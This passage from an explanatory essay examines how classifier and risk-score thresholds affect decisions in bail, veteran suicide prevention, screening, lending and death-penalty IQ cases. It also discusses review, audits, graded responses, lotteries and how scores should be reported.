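Hiding the label would not remove every jump, because judges also react to arbitrary cutoffs that don't come from an algorithm. Campbell (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania were 3.5 percentage points more likely to incarcerate offenders just after their 20th birthday than just before it. Campbell looked for a conscious reason and found none, so the most likely explanation is an unconscious response to the first digit of the age.

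A similar method, with a date as the dividing line, can test whether introducing scores improves outcomes. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers) compares defendants booked just before and just after a Texas county adopted a risk score. After the change, judges released more people without requiring money, and fewer people stayed in jail before trial. Violent reoffending before trial did not rise, though non-violent reoffending may have risen slightly. These results measure the effect of the whole policy, including on clear cases, so they don't show that judges handled borderline defendants well.

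### A threshold for offering help

REACH VET, a suicide prevention programme for US veterans, uses a statistical model with a threshold that flags the 0.1% of patients at highest risk. Clinicians then review these patients' care.

*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* compares these patients with a control group from the next tier, from the top 0.1% to the top 0.3%, before and during the programme. If the gap between the tiers changes when the programme starts, the programme is a likely cause. This design, called difference-in-differences, is weaker than a comparison right at the threshold, because the second tier contains twice as many people as the first and many of them are not close to the threshold.

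An earlier study, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, found that the programme was associated with a fall of 0.05 in the probability of a recorded suicide attempt in the next six months (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.06) and a rise of 0.08 in the probability of a new suicide safety plan (0.06 to 0.10). Better recording is unlikely to explain the fall in attempts, because closer contact with clinicians would normally lead them to record more. A veteran just outside the top 0.1% has nearly the same risk as one just inside it, but their clinician does not get the same prompt to act.

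### A randomised trial of advice to a judge

The strongest evidence on whether advice improves decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and eight facts about criminal history to predict whether an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the predictions into a recommendation.

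*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial, which randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's advice in each case. The next table is based on case counts from an earlier version of the study (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
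| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |
| Decisions that differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |

The judge became more likely to impose cash bail when the advice recommended it and less likely when the advice recommended against it. These changes almost cancelled out, so anyone who looked only at the overall rate of cash bail would conclude that the advice had no effect.

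To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers counted two kinds of error. A false positive was cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, and a false negative was a signature bond followed by a new crime. But nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

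If cases are randomly assigned to be heard with or without advice, a trial can measure the difference in errors without knowing the total in either group. Suppose the judge hears 1,000 cases with advice and 1,000 without. Each group should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these people without advice and 620 with it, the advice has prevented 20 false positives, whether each group contains 700 such people or 800.

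The advice made no significant difference to the overall error rate, the share of false positives or the share of false negatives. This was also true for men, women, white people and non-white people separately. The judge overrode the PSA less often when given the advice, but the remaining overrides were not clearly better chosen.

One possible reason is that the advice wasn't good enough to help. The researchers calculated that if the PSA had made every decision, it would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. People who think an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime should prefer the judge. For people who care relatively more about missed crimes, the data did not show which was better. Llama 3, an openly available language model, also produced more false positives than the judge. It is far behind current models, but a better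 model with the same inputs would still have no other information about the person.

These interim results cover the first 12 of the trial's 30 months. The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA's advice, so anything the judge learned from the advice could have carried over to the cases without it, which would make the advice look less influential than it was. Even so, the trial seriously challenges the argument that a score must help because a judge can always ignore it when it is wrong.

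### When people override

A study of child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County found a more encouraging result. A technical fault had made the county's screening tool show wrong scores for some reports. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners had seen. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when it had shown a wrong score, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

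The screeners could catch these mistakes because they had other information, including the call itself. If a caller describes serious injuries and the screen shows a low score, something is evidently wrong. That is different from recognising that a correctly calculated 18 should have been a 17. The study is good evidence that people can catch faulty inputs, which may occur at any score, but weaker evidence that they can decide borderline cases correctly.

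In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. To get around the selective labels problem, the researchers relied on the random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges are more lenient than others, so the behavior of defendants they release shows what similar defendants jailed by stricter judges might have done.

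The result seems to contradict the Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the tool. But the courts and tools were different, and Ben-Michael and colleagues compared all of the judge's decisions with the PSA's, while Angelova and colleagues singled out the overrides. A court can't assume that either result applies to its own judges.

Reviewers also vary widely in how often they override a tool. Some judges follow a risk tool's recommendations most of the time and others only rarely, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool. The study points to organisational causes. Distrust of algorithms didn't explain the judges' behaviour, since even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised that particular tool. When judges ignore a tool, its labels have little effect,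 good or bad, even in borderline cases.

The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

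Courts seem less prone to this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in criminal justice and found frequent overrides and no evidence of over-reliance. In Virginia, one tool's recommendations influenced sentencing less over time. Judges may differ from the radiologists in the mammogram experiment because they have their own reasons for a decision, such as the seriousness of the charge, while radiologists are trying to answer the same question as the software. Some British investigators acted on face matches without enough other checks, and they appear to have been more like the radiologists.

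But frequent overrides don't prove that reviewers are independent. The Dane County judge departed from about a quarter of the recommendations, but the judge's decisions still moved towards them. Kentucky's judges kept full discretion, yet their decisions changed at the threshold. An agency that cites a high override rate as proof of meaningful review has not shown that its reviewers treat people just above and just below the threshold alike.

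### Does the reviewer know anything new?

A perfect reviewer would reduce expected harm the most by reviewing cases near the threshold, as the previous section showed. But real reviewers may have difficulty with the same cases as the classifier. A blurred mammogram is hard for both to classify, and a defendant's mixed record gives both little evidence for a prediction.

Suppose that 100 people each have a 50% risk based on the classifier's inputs, and that false positives and false negatives are equally bad. A reviewer with the same information can expect to get 50 right, however carefully they think. If the reviewer learns a new fact that splits the group into 50 people with an 80% risk and 50 with a 20% risk, they can expect to get 80 right. If the new fact is irrelevant, they will still get 50 right on average. Two reviewers who each rely on a different irrelevant fact will also disagree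 on about half of the people, so review makes the decisions less consistent without making them more accurate.

Judges seem to use some facts that help predict misconduct before trial and others that help little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later version of the study by Angelova and colleagues, which collected extra details from case reports to find out why some judges beat the algorithm. The better judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from 62 judges.

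Human errors aren't confined to borderline cases either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also discuss a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which compared judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning model's predictions. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk people whose current charge was minor and too harsh with low-risk people whose current charge was serious. If those judges had reviewed only the cases with middle scores and followed the model for the rest, they would have avoided many of their mistakes.

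Ben-Michael and colleagues reached a compatible result by searching for the cases in which the judge should follow the PSA. They found only those with fairly high scores for missing court and for new crime, plus a warning of violence. In all other cases, the judge did better relying on their own judgment. Showing the PSA's advice in just those high-scoring cases with a violence warning would have prevented only about one error per 100 cases, compared with never showing it.

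Both studies give some support to letting people decide cases with middle scores. This seems to be because these algorithms helped little with those cases, rather than because judges decided them especially well. The argument for human review is much stronger when an agency can name information that its reviewers have and its classifier lacks.

### Ways to organise a review

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the score protects their independence. Experiments show that judges' estimates tend to shift towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. But once people have committed to a judgment, they may ignore good advice as well as bad. In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, algorithmic advice led participants to change their predictions in only 7% of cases. In another, participants who received advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't,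 but still significantly less accurately than the algorithm. Recording a first judgment also lets the agency check later whether reviewers tended to improve or worsen their decisions after seeing the score.

A second reader helps if the two readers make different mistakes. In British breast screening, a third reader may settle disagreements between the first two, which amounts to a majority vote among three. If each reader is wrong about 20% of borderline cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If half of each reader's errors come from cases that everyone gets wrong, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time. If all three accept the same mistaken AI label, the extra readers don't correct it. The second reader should therefore work without seeing the first reader's opinion, and preferably without seeing the AI's. The Swedish screening trial described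 earlier gave a second reader only to women with the highest scores, so it doesn't show whether a second reader helps with middling scores.

Extra testing is more likely to resolve a borderline case than another look at the same file, because it adds new information. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 6% risk of ovarian cancer, the harm-based threshold from the earlier example, and are given a further test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The test would be positive for 148 patients, 54 of whom have cancer, so the risk in this group would be 36%. Among the 852 with a negative result, the risk would be 0.7%. Both groups would then be far from the threshold. This calculation assumes that the test's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, which is less likely if both rely on the same kind of scan.

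Reviewers also need time to use any extra information. Pretrial hearings in the US last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). A judge probably could not investigate a borderline score in that time. Suppose a court has five hours for 100 hearings, or three minutes each. If it spent two minutes on each of 80 clear cases, it would have seven minutes for each of the other 20. A court could test whether seven minutes would produce better decisions than three by randomly assigning longer hearings.

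Feedback may matter as much as time. In an experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, but they learned after each prediction whether it was right. In studies without immediate feedback, people did much worse. A judge may wait months to learn how a released defendant behaved, and never learns how a detained one would have behaved if released. An agency can at least send reviewers the outcomes it observes.

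### What appeals miss

Appeals are another form of human review, but they are a poor way to measure errors because they reveal false positives and almost never reveal false negatives, except when the harm later becomes obvious. Someone wrongly investigated for fraud has a strong reason to complain, but someone who committed fraud and escaped investigation will want to keep quiet. A patient whose cancer the classifier missed doesn't know there is a mistake to complain about.

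Which errors people contest depends on what they want from the decision. When an agency uses a classifier to find people who qualify for help, those it wrongly leaves out may appeal if they know they were considered. Those who get help they don't need rarely object, because people tend to stay silent about mistakes that benefit them.

An agency that sets its threshold according to successful appeals will therefore raise it. In the first section's invented example, raising the threshold cuts false positives from 495 to 99 but increases misses from 10 to 30. If one in five wrongly flagged people appeals and wins, successful appeals fall from 99 to about 20. This looks like a great improvement because the appeals record doesn't include misses, which have tripled.

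To find the misses, an agency has to check people whom nobody has complained about. A simple random sample is inefficient, because so few of the unflagged people have the condition. At the higher threshold, 9,831 people are unflagged, and a random sample of 200 would contain 0.6 misses on average. More than half of these samples would contain none, so the agency could easily conclude that its classifier misses nobody.

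Sampling close to the threshold works much better. In the example, 416 unflagged people have scores between the two thresholds, and 20 of them have the condition. A sample of 200 from this group would contain nearly 10 misses on average. The agency still needs a smaller random sample from the lower scores, because the other 10 misses are there. Misses far below the threshold may also have different causes from borderline ones.

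The audit should also include people just above the threshold. If auditors receive cases from both sides in random order, without scores or labels, they can't defer to the classifier. The agency also learns how common the condition is near the threshold and can compare this with the risk at which it meant to act. In the example, about 5% of the people between the two thresholds have the condition. If the harms justify action only when the risk is at least 10%, the 20 misses in that group are not by themselves a reason to lower the threshold. If they justify action at 3%, the agency is failing to flag people it should.

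Auditing the cases above the threshold is harder when the action taken prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A welfare office can investigate a flagged claimant and find out whether there was fraud, but a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done, and a bank can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A bank could approve a small random share of the applicants just on the wrong side of its threshold and see how many repay. The expected cost is low because their risk is close to the level the bank already accepts, and the bank would find mistakes that its records and appeals process can't show.

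## Is it fair to treat nearly identical cases differently?

Somebody will score just below the threshold, even if it is set where it does the least harm and reviewers catch many of the mistakes around it. Suppose a college pays a bursary of £5,000 to every student whose score for financial need is 0.50 or more. Ann scores 0.51 and gets the money, while Ben scores 0.49 and gets nothing. Ben objects that the college should treat like cases alike, and that his case is like Ann's. His objection isn't about group error rates, since he and Ann may belong to all the same groups.

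### What does the complaint demand?

Saying that it applied one rule to everybody would be a weak defence for the college, because people can consistently follow a rule that has no good reason behind it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness, gives the example of a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) draw on the legal scholar Peter Westen's point that people are alike or unlike only for some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who make widgets equally well are alike to a widget factory but not to a men's basketball team. Ann and Ben are almost alike for the purpose of the bursary, and the gap between their scores may be only noise.

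Ben still can't demand that near-equals always get the same treatment. Scores of 0.49 and 0.50 are close, as are 0.48 and 0.49, and so on down to zero. If every neighbouring pair had to get the same amount, everyone would get the same amount, whatever their need. A more modest demand is that the difference in treatment should be in proportion to the difference between the cases. If T(s) is the treatment for a score of s, then for any two scores a and b,

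|T(a) − T(b)| ≤ L × |a − b|

where L is some fixed limit. A threshold breaks this rule for every value of L, because the payment jumps by £5,000 however close the two scores are. A bursary of £10,000 times the score obeys it. Ann would get £5,100 and Ben £4,900.

### What a bright line is good for

A bright line, like the fixed thresholds described earlier, is predictable, consistent and hard to bend as a favor. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) compares a ban on driving above 60 miles per hour with a ban on driving at an unsafe speed. The 60 limit catches a careful driver doing 65 on an empty road and misses a reckless one doing 59 on ice. But drivers know what it forbids, and police officers have less room for bias.

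These advantages come from the rule's precision and have little to do with how sharply the consequences change at the threshold. A flat $100 fine for speeding and a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit are equally precise, but a driver going 61 in a 60 mph zone pays $100 under the first and $10 under the second. Much of the standard defence of bright lines therefore applies to any clear rule, including one with gradual consequences.

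### Consequences that grow with the score

Kolber, a law professor, calls a relationship "smooth" if a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. It is "bumpy" if a small change sometimes does nothing and sometimes has a dramatic effect, as with an ordinary light switch. Eisenberg notes in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* that criminal law has many bumps, although proportionality would suggest smoothness. In Arkansas, for example, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence, while selling them at 1,001 feet adds nothing.

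People often defend such rules by saying that the law has to draw a line somewhere. Kolber considers this entirely inadequate, because a legislature could instead add one day in prison for each foot inside the zone.

| Distance from the school | Flat addition | Graded addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 feet | None | None |
| 999 feet | 10 years | 1 day |
| 900 feet | 10 years | 100 days |
| 500 feet | 10 years | 500 days |
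| Next to the school | 10 years | About 2.7 years |

The argument holds whether prison is meant to give offenders what they deserve or to prevent crime, because on either view the right sentence generally rises gradually with the seriousness of the offence. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, adds that smooth rules limit the damage from a misplaced line. They also limit the damage from measurement errors. If the police get the distance wrong by five feet, the graded addition is wrong by at most five days, but the flat one could be wrong by ten years.

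US accident law has largely replaced a strict cutoff with graded payments. Many states used to deny victims any compensation if their own carelessness had contributed even slightly to the accident. Most now reduce the payment according to the victim's share of the fault, though some still pay nothing if that share is above a set limit. A victim who was 5% responsible for a $100,000 loss would once have received nothing and would now receive $95,000.

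Kolber accepts that smoothing has drawbacks. Courts must find out how far someone went past a line, not just whether they crossed it. Penalties can become harder to predict, and judges with more discretion may use it in biased ways. Some steps can't be smoothed, since the difference between no nights in prison and one is much greater than the difference between 999 and 1,000.

A classifier already produces a score for each case, so grading the response takes little extra work. But a graded response needs accurate scores along the whole scale, while a threshold needs them only near the cutoff. If the college gives a student 0.8 instead of the correct 0.9, the graded bursary is £1,000 too low. With a threshold, the same mistake doesn't change the bursary, because both scores fall on the same side of the cutoff.

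### Monitoring can be graded, but can arrest?

Suppose a probation service visits people 20 times a year if their predicted risk of reoffending is 50% or more, and otherwise does not visit them. One person has a risk of 51% and another 49%. Ten visits cut a person's risk by 25%, and 20 visits cut it by 35%. Giving all 20 visits to the first person prevents 0.51 × 0.35 ≈ 0.18 offences on average. Giving each person ten visits prevents 0.25 × (0.51 + 0.49) = 0.25.

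The graded plan does better because the early visits help most. It also changes less when the model is retrained. If the service sets the number of visits at 20 times the risk, a shift of four percentage points changes the plan by less than one visit, while under the threshold it could add or remove all 20. However, if the visits worked only as a full course of 20, splitting them would waste them all. Grading also gives visits to people who would get none under the threshold. Someone with a 5% risk would get one visit a year, so the service would probably want to set a minimum risk. That would be another threshold, but crossing it would matter much less.

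Police can't partly arrest someone, so Kolber accepts that a bumpy rule may be best for arrests. He discusses *United States v. Watson* (1976), in which the Supreme Court upheld an arrest without a warrant because the officer had good grounds to suspect a felony. Whether a crime is a felony is a crude measure of its seriousness. The category has widened so much over the centuries that it now includes kidnapping, once a lesser offence. But police can apply it easily.

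Arrests also show a limit of the argument for smoothness. Distance from a school and share of the fault vary by degree, but most classifier scores measure how likely something is. When a classifier gives someone a 50% chance of being the wanted man, that person is still either the wanted man or someone else.

Kolber notes that criminal trials and plea bargains handle uncertainty differently. A jury should acquit if it has a slight but reasonable doubt. Otherwise it convicts, and the sentence usually isn't reduced because the case was close. Yet a defendant facing a 50% chance of a ten-year sentence might accept a plea bargain of five years. Kolber leaves open which approach is just. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 50% chance of being guilty. If they all received five years, about 50 innocent people would serve a total of 250 years in prison. Scaling the response to the probability therefore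 seems reasonable for offers of help or light checks, but not for punishment.

Before an arrest, police can investigate in steps and require stronger evidence for each more intrusive one. They can compare another photograph, check where the person was that day or ask for identification. Each step still has its own threshold, but a mistake at an early step does less harm.

### Drawing lots among borderline candidates

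People can share the chance of getting a good that can't itself be divided, such as a kidney or a place on a course. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's theory of claims. A claim is a reason of fairness, such as need or merit, for someone to receive a good. Broome thinks two patients with equal claims to one kidney should have an equal chance of getting it. If one has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney and the other 49%, he finds it implausible that the second should have no chance of getting it. He therefore favours a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have a better chance.

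Suppose a training course has ten places left and fourteen applicants, whose scores are so close that nobody can tell who is stronger. If the organisers go by rank, ten applicants are certain of a place and four have no chance. In an equal lottery, each has a 10/14, or 71%, chance. If every applicant has a 60% chance of completing the course, both methods produce six completions on average, but with the lottery nobody loses a place because of a meaningless difference in rank.

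One objection is that scores usually contain some information, even when it is weak. Suppose the ten highest-ranked applicants each have a 62% chance of completing the course and the other four 55%. Choosing by rank would produce 6.2 completions on average, compared with 6.0 from the lottery, so the lottery would lose one completion for every 50 places. That loss may be acceptable for a training course, but it would be much harder to accept if the places were donor kidneys and the completions were lives saved.

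Jain and colleagues found a similarly small loss in Swiss unemployment records. They imagined a programme with places for a quarter of jobseekers, meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When the highest scorers got all the places, about 63% of the places went to such people. When the highest scorers got only half the places and the rest were assigned by lottery among people on either side of the cutoff, that share fell by less than one percentage point.

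They also tried a lottery with random forests, based on disagreement between 11 retrained versions. People ranked in the top quarter by every version got a place automatically, and those ranked there by only some versions entered a weighted draw. The success rate fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. When they instead randomised the same number of places near the line, it was 63.7%. Drawing lots where the models disagree seems to discard less information than drawing them wherever scores are close.

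The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery will sometimes favour a very weak claim over a very strong one. In the kidney example, a patient with a 1% chance of survival could win against one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the lottery to people near the line, but this creates new cutoffs at the edges of the pool. On the training course, the weakest of the fourteen applicants in the lottery has a 71% chance of a place, and the next applicant down has none.

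A chance that rises gradually with the score avoids this. If it rose steadily from zero at 0.45 to 100% at 0.55, Ben at 0.49 would have a 40% chance and Ann at 0.51 would have a 60% chance. This is Kolber's dimmer switch again, except that the score changes the chance of receiving the good instead of the amount.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question Broome's theory itself, pointing out that he offers no argument for weighted lotteries beyond finding them plausible. They suggest that fairness may simply require giving goods to the people with the strongest claims. Their doubt applies when claims really are unequal. It does not weaken the case for an equal lottery among the fourteen applicants, as long as nobody can tell them apart.

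People may also see a lottery as a way of avoiding responsibility. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* observes that we would hardly tolerate an employer or lender who decided by flipping a coin, because that doesn't treat the decision as seriously as it deserves. In response to a similar complaint, Creel and Hellman say that an institution can have a reason for choosing a lottery, such as believing it is the fairest method.

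That reply is convincing only if the institution has tried to tell the candidates apart. If a ten-minute interview would identify the stronger applicants, drawing lots instead is an evasion. The institution should also be able to explain how it chose which candidates entered the lottery. Some schools and medical schools have admitted students by lottery, and hospitals have used lotteries for scarce Covid-19 treatments, so the method is at least workable.

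Drawing lots doesn't suit every threshold. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a court must judge each defendant separately and not in competition with others. There is also no reason to draw lots when nothing is scarce. A hospital that can offer a biopsy to every borderline patient should decide by weighing the harms.

### When every institution uses the same score

Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. If one lender turns Ben down for a poor reason, he can try another. By "arbitrary" they mean that the selection method serves the decision-maker's aims badly. A lender who rejects good borrowers loses money, but has no duty to the borrowers to pursue profit efficiently. Creel and Hellman make several exceptions, including racial discrimination, broken promises and criminal justice.

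Creel and Hellman think a distinct wrong arises when many institutions use the same algorithm, or train different ones on the same data, and people are excluded from a broad range of opportunities without a strong enough reason to justify it. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a training dataset all happened to be terrible employees. A model might learn to reject Williams graduates, and every employer using it would then turn them away. By 2021, more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same screening firm, HireVue. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) likewise describes shared algorithms as severe bottlenecks in people's access to opportunities.

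Borderline applicants have the most to lose when lenders share a model. Suppose 100 people each have a 40% chance of scoring above a lender's threshold, and there are five lenders. If the lenders' models make independent errors, about 8 people are refused by all five (0.6⁵ = 0.08). If the lenders share one model, about 60 people are refused by all five. The average number of approvals is 200 in both cases, but with a shared model they all go to the same 40 or so people.

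Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is normally fixed. If three candidates apply for two jobs, one will miss out however many algorithms the firms use. Independent models seem to help only if we assume that every firm hires everyone above a fixed threshold, which means assuming extra jobs. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a shared algorithm isn't clearly more likely to shut out a whole social group, and that it may make discrimination easier to detect.

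This reply is strong for jobs but weaker for loans, because lenders don't have a fixed number of loans to give. In the example, five independent lenders would together offer credit to 92 people instead of 40. Some of the extra borrowers would default, so the increase isn't entirely a benefit. The reply also doesn't fully answer the Williams graduate's complaint that every employer rejected them for the same worthless reason, because the reason is still worthless even if hiring the graduate would have left someone else unemployed.

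A separate objection concerns the quality of the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a shared algorithm can make a group of firms choose worse candidates overall, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for any one firm. Independent algorithms together draw on more information. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this objection has some force. They suggest combining many algorithms into one, but aren't sure whether this is practical.

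Lotteries can also reduce repeated exclusion if each institution runs a separate one. In one set of simulations by Jain and colleagues with more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by over 20% when lotteries reduced the expected benefit by about 2%.

### IQ limits and the death penalty

US courts have had to decide how to treat borderline scores on psychological tests that could determine whether a person is executed. These cases set no rules for AI classifiers, but they show how judges responded to a rigid threshold on an imprecise measurement.

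In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that executing people with an intellectual disability is unconstitutional, and left the states to decide how to apply the ruling. Florida set a strict IQ limit of 70, and prisoners who scored higher could not present other evidence of disability. One of them, Hall, had seven valid scores between 71 and 80.

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court rejected the rule because Florida treated the score as conclusive, although experts would look at other evidence, and ignored the test's margin of error. States could still use the number 70, but the Court required them to allow for the error around it.

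The U.S. Supreme Court opinions in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) describe a harder case. Joseph Smith, sentenced to death in Alabama for a 1997 murder, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. Alabama requires prisoners to prove an IQ of 70 or below. Given the margin of error, the 72 could have meant an IQ as low as 69, and a federal trial judge called the case close. After considering school records and testimony about how Smith coped with daily life, the judge found him intellectually disabled and overturned the death sentence.

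Smith's five scores averaged 74.6. If each test had an independent error with a standard deviation of three points, the error in the average would have a standard deviation of 3 / √5, or about 1.3 points. An IQ of 70 would then be more than three standard deviations below the average, and so very unlikely. Justice Thomas, dissenting, called the lower courts' approach statistically indefensible. But the calculation fails if the tests share an error, just as averaging several models doesn't correct a mistake they all make. The Supreme Court had already warned in *Hall* that a flawed test can repeatedly give similar wrong scores.

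The Supreme Court dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 as "improvidently granted", meaning it should not have agreed to hear it. The vote was 5–4, according to The Arc's *Hamm v. Smith Explained*, and the majority gave no reasons. The dismissal left the lower court's decision in place, which effectively spares Smith from execution, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner's life* (2026). The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that how courts should combine several scores remains an open question.

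Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote that the case offered no good basis for choosing a method. Alabama had suggested several, including the median, the average and the highest score, but none of the expert witnesses had used any of them. Experts disagree even about which way to adjust. The main dissent argued that a person's higher scores are the better guide, while a professional association told the Court that when all the scores are near the limit, the true score may be even lower.

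An execution can't be partial, and nobody proposes deciding one by lottery. *Hall* changed the consequence of a score near the line, so that it leads to a fuller examination instead of a final answer. This resembles a review band, and it also has a cutoff. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), a score of 74 had a range of 69 to 79, so the Court required the state's judges to consider other evidence. With the same margin, a single score of 76 would have a range of 71 to 81, and the reasoning in *Moore* would not require them to consider other evidence.

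## How should borderline results be reported?

The judges in *Hall* could allow for error in an IQ score because the test's margin of error is known. People who receive a classifier's result often see no margin of error, and sometimes no score or threshold either. The information they need depends on what they have to do. A loan officer must approve or refuse, and the applicant may want to challenge a refusal. A researcher needs to know how often such decisions are wrong, and the public may ask whether the system should be in use at all.

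### Should the decision-maker see a score or a label?

Wynants and colleagues argue for reporting the score, provided it is a calibrated probability. If a woman has a 30% risk of cancer and the threshold is 31%, a doctor who sees only the words "low risk" may manage her case quite differently from one who sees the number. They think a calibrated risk can help even when the model is poor at separating people who will have the outcome from those who won't. Couples who have trouble conceiving, for example, can use an estimated chance of pregnancy when they discuss what to do next. Where a guideline sets a threshold, they suggest telling the patient both the estimated risk and the threshold.

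This argument assumes that people use the number well. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested that assumption on 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 simplified versions of real loan applications, which included the applicant's income, age, time in their current job and credit scores. The specialists earned ten cents each time they approved a loan the borrower repaid on time or refused one the borrower didn't.

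An AI model trained on about 300,000 past applicants estimated each applicant's chance of repaying. It had all the information the specialists had. Each specialist decided ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
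| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The specialists did best when they knew only whether the score was above 50, although the full score contains more information. Neither the full score nor the labels with cutoffs at 30 and 70 were significantly better than no AI. The label with a cutoff at 50 also saved about three seconds per application compared with the full score.

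This is probably because the specialists gave their own reading of the application too much weight. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a score of 58, which already accounts for their short time in their current job. A specialist who worries about the job may mark the applicant down for it again and refuse the loan. If the specialist sees only "above 50", the score could just as well be 90, so approval is more likely. The label helps only if its cutoff is in the right place. Because the experiment treated both errors as equally bad, somebody relying on the AI alone would switch from refusing to approving at 50. A cutoff of 70 groups an applicant who scores 65, whom the specialist should approve, with one who scores 10.

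The label at 50 therefore worked by making people follow the AI more closely. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, so a bank in this position would make more correct decisions by letting the AI decide. The label is useful if a person must make the final decision, perhaps for legal reasons, and has no information that the AI lacks.

A label isn't enough for a reader with extra information. A call screener who has heard a worrying detail on the phone needs to know whether the score is just below the threshold or far below it, because that affects how much the detail should count. The experiment didn't test this. A label also suits only one way of weighing the harms. The bank in an earlier example should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 90%, so "above 50" would be nearly useless to it. Patients have the same problem when they differ in how they weigh an operation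 against a missed cancer, and Wynants and colleagues mainly have such patients in mind.

A label therefore seems better for routine decisions when people agree on the harms and the reader has no outside information. A calibrated risk seems better when the reader has information the model lacks or when people's values differ. A label with only two values hides which cases are close, but a third value can identify them. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention the automated systems that US mortgage lenders use, which return results including "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". A loan officer who sees "Refer" can tell that the case needs attention without interpreting a number.

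### Evidence that disappears at a threshold

Forensic scientists have argued for decades about labels such as "match". Suppose police find a splinter of glass on a suspect's jacket, and a laboratory measures how strongly the splinter and glass from a broken window bend light. Under one traditional method, the laboratory reports a match if the measurements differ by less than three standard errors. Otherwise, it reports that the splinter came from somewhere else. Critics call this "falling off a cliff", because a jury would hear strong evidence against the suspect at a difference of 2.9 standard errors and none at 3.1. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, though, the evidence is only about 1.8 times as strong at 2.9 as at 3.1.

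The critics want laboratories to report a likelihood ratio, which falls gradually as the difference grows. Defenders of categories reply that jurors may misunderstand a ratio, and that a fixed rule stops an examiner from declaring a match on weak evidence. A ratio can also be badly calibrated, as the tests of face recognisers showed.

Many laboratories compromise by translating likelihood ratios into words, which reintroduces thresholds, though with smaller jumps between categories. On one European scale, a ratio just below 1,000 gives "moderately strong" support and one just above it gives "strong" support. Printing the number beside the words mostly solves this, since readers can see that 990 and 1,010 are nearly the same.

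### Turnitin's asterisk

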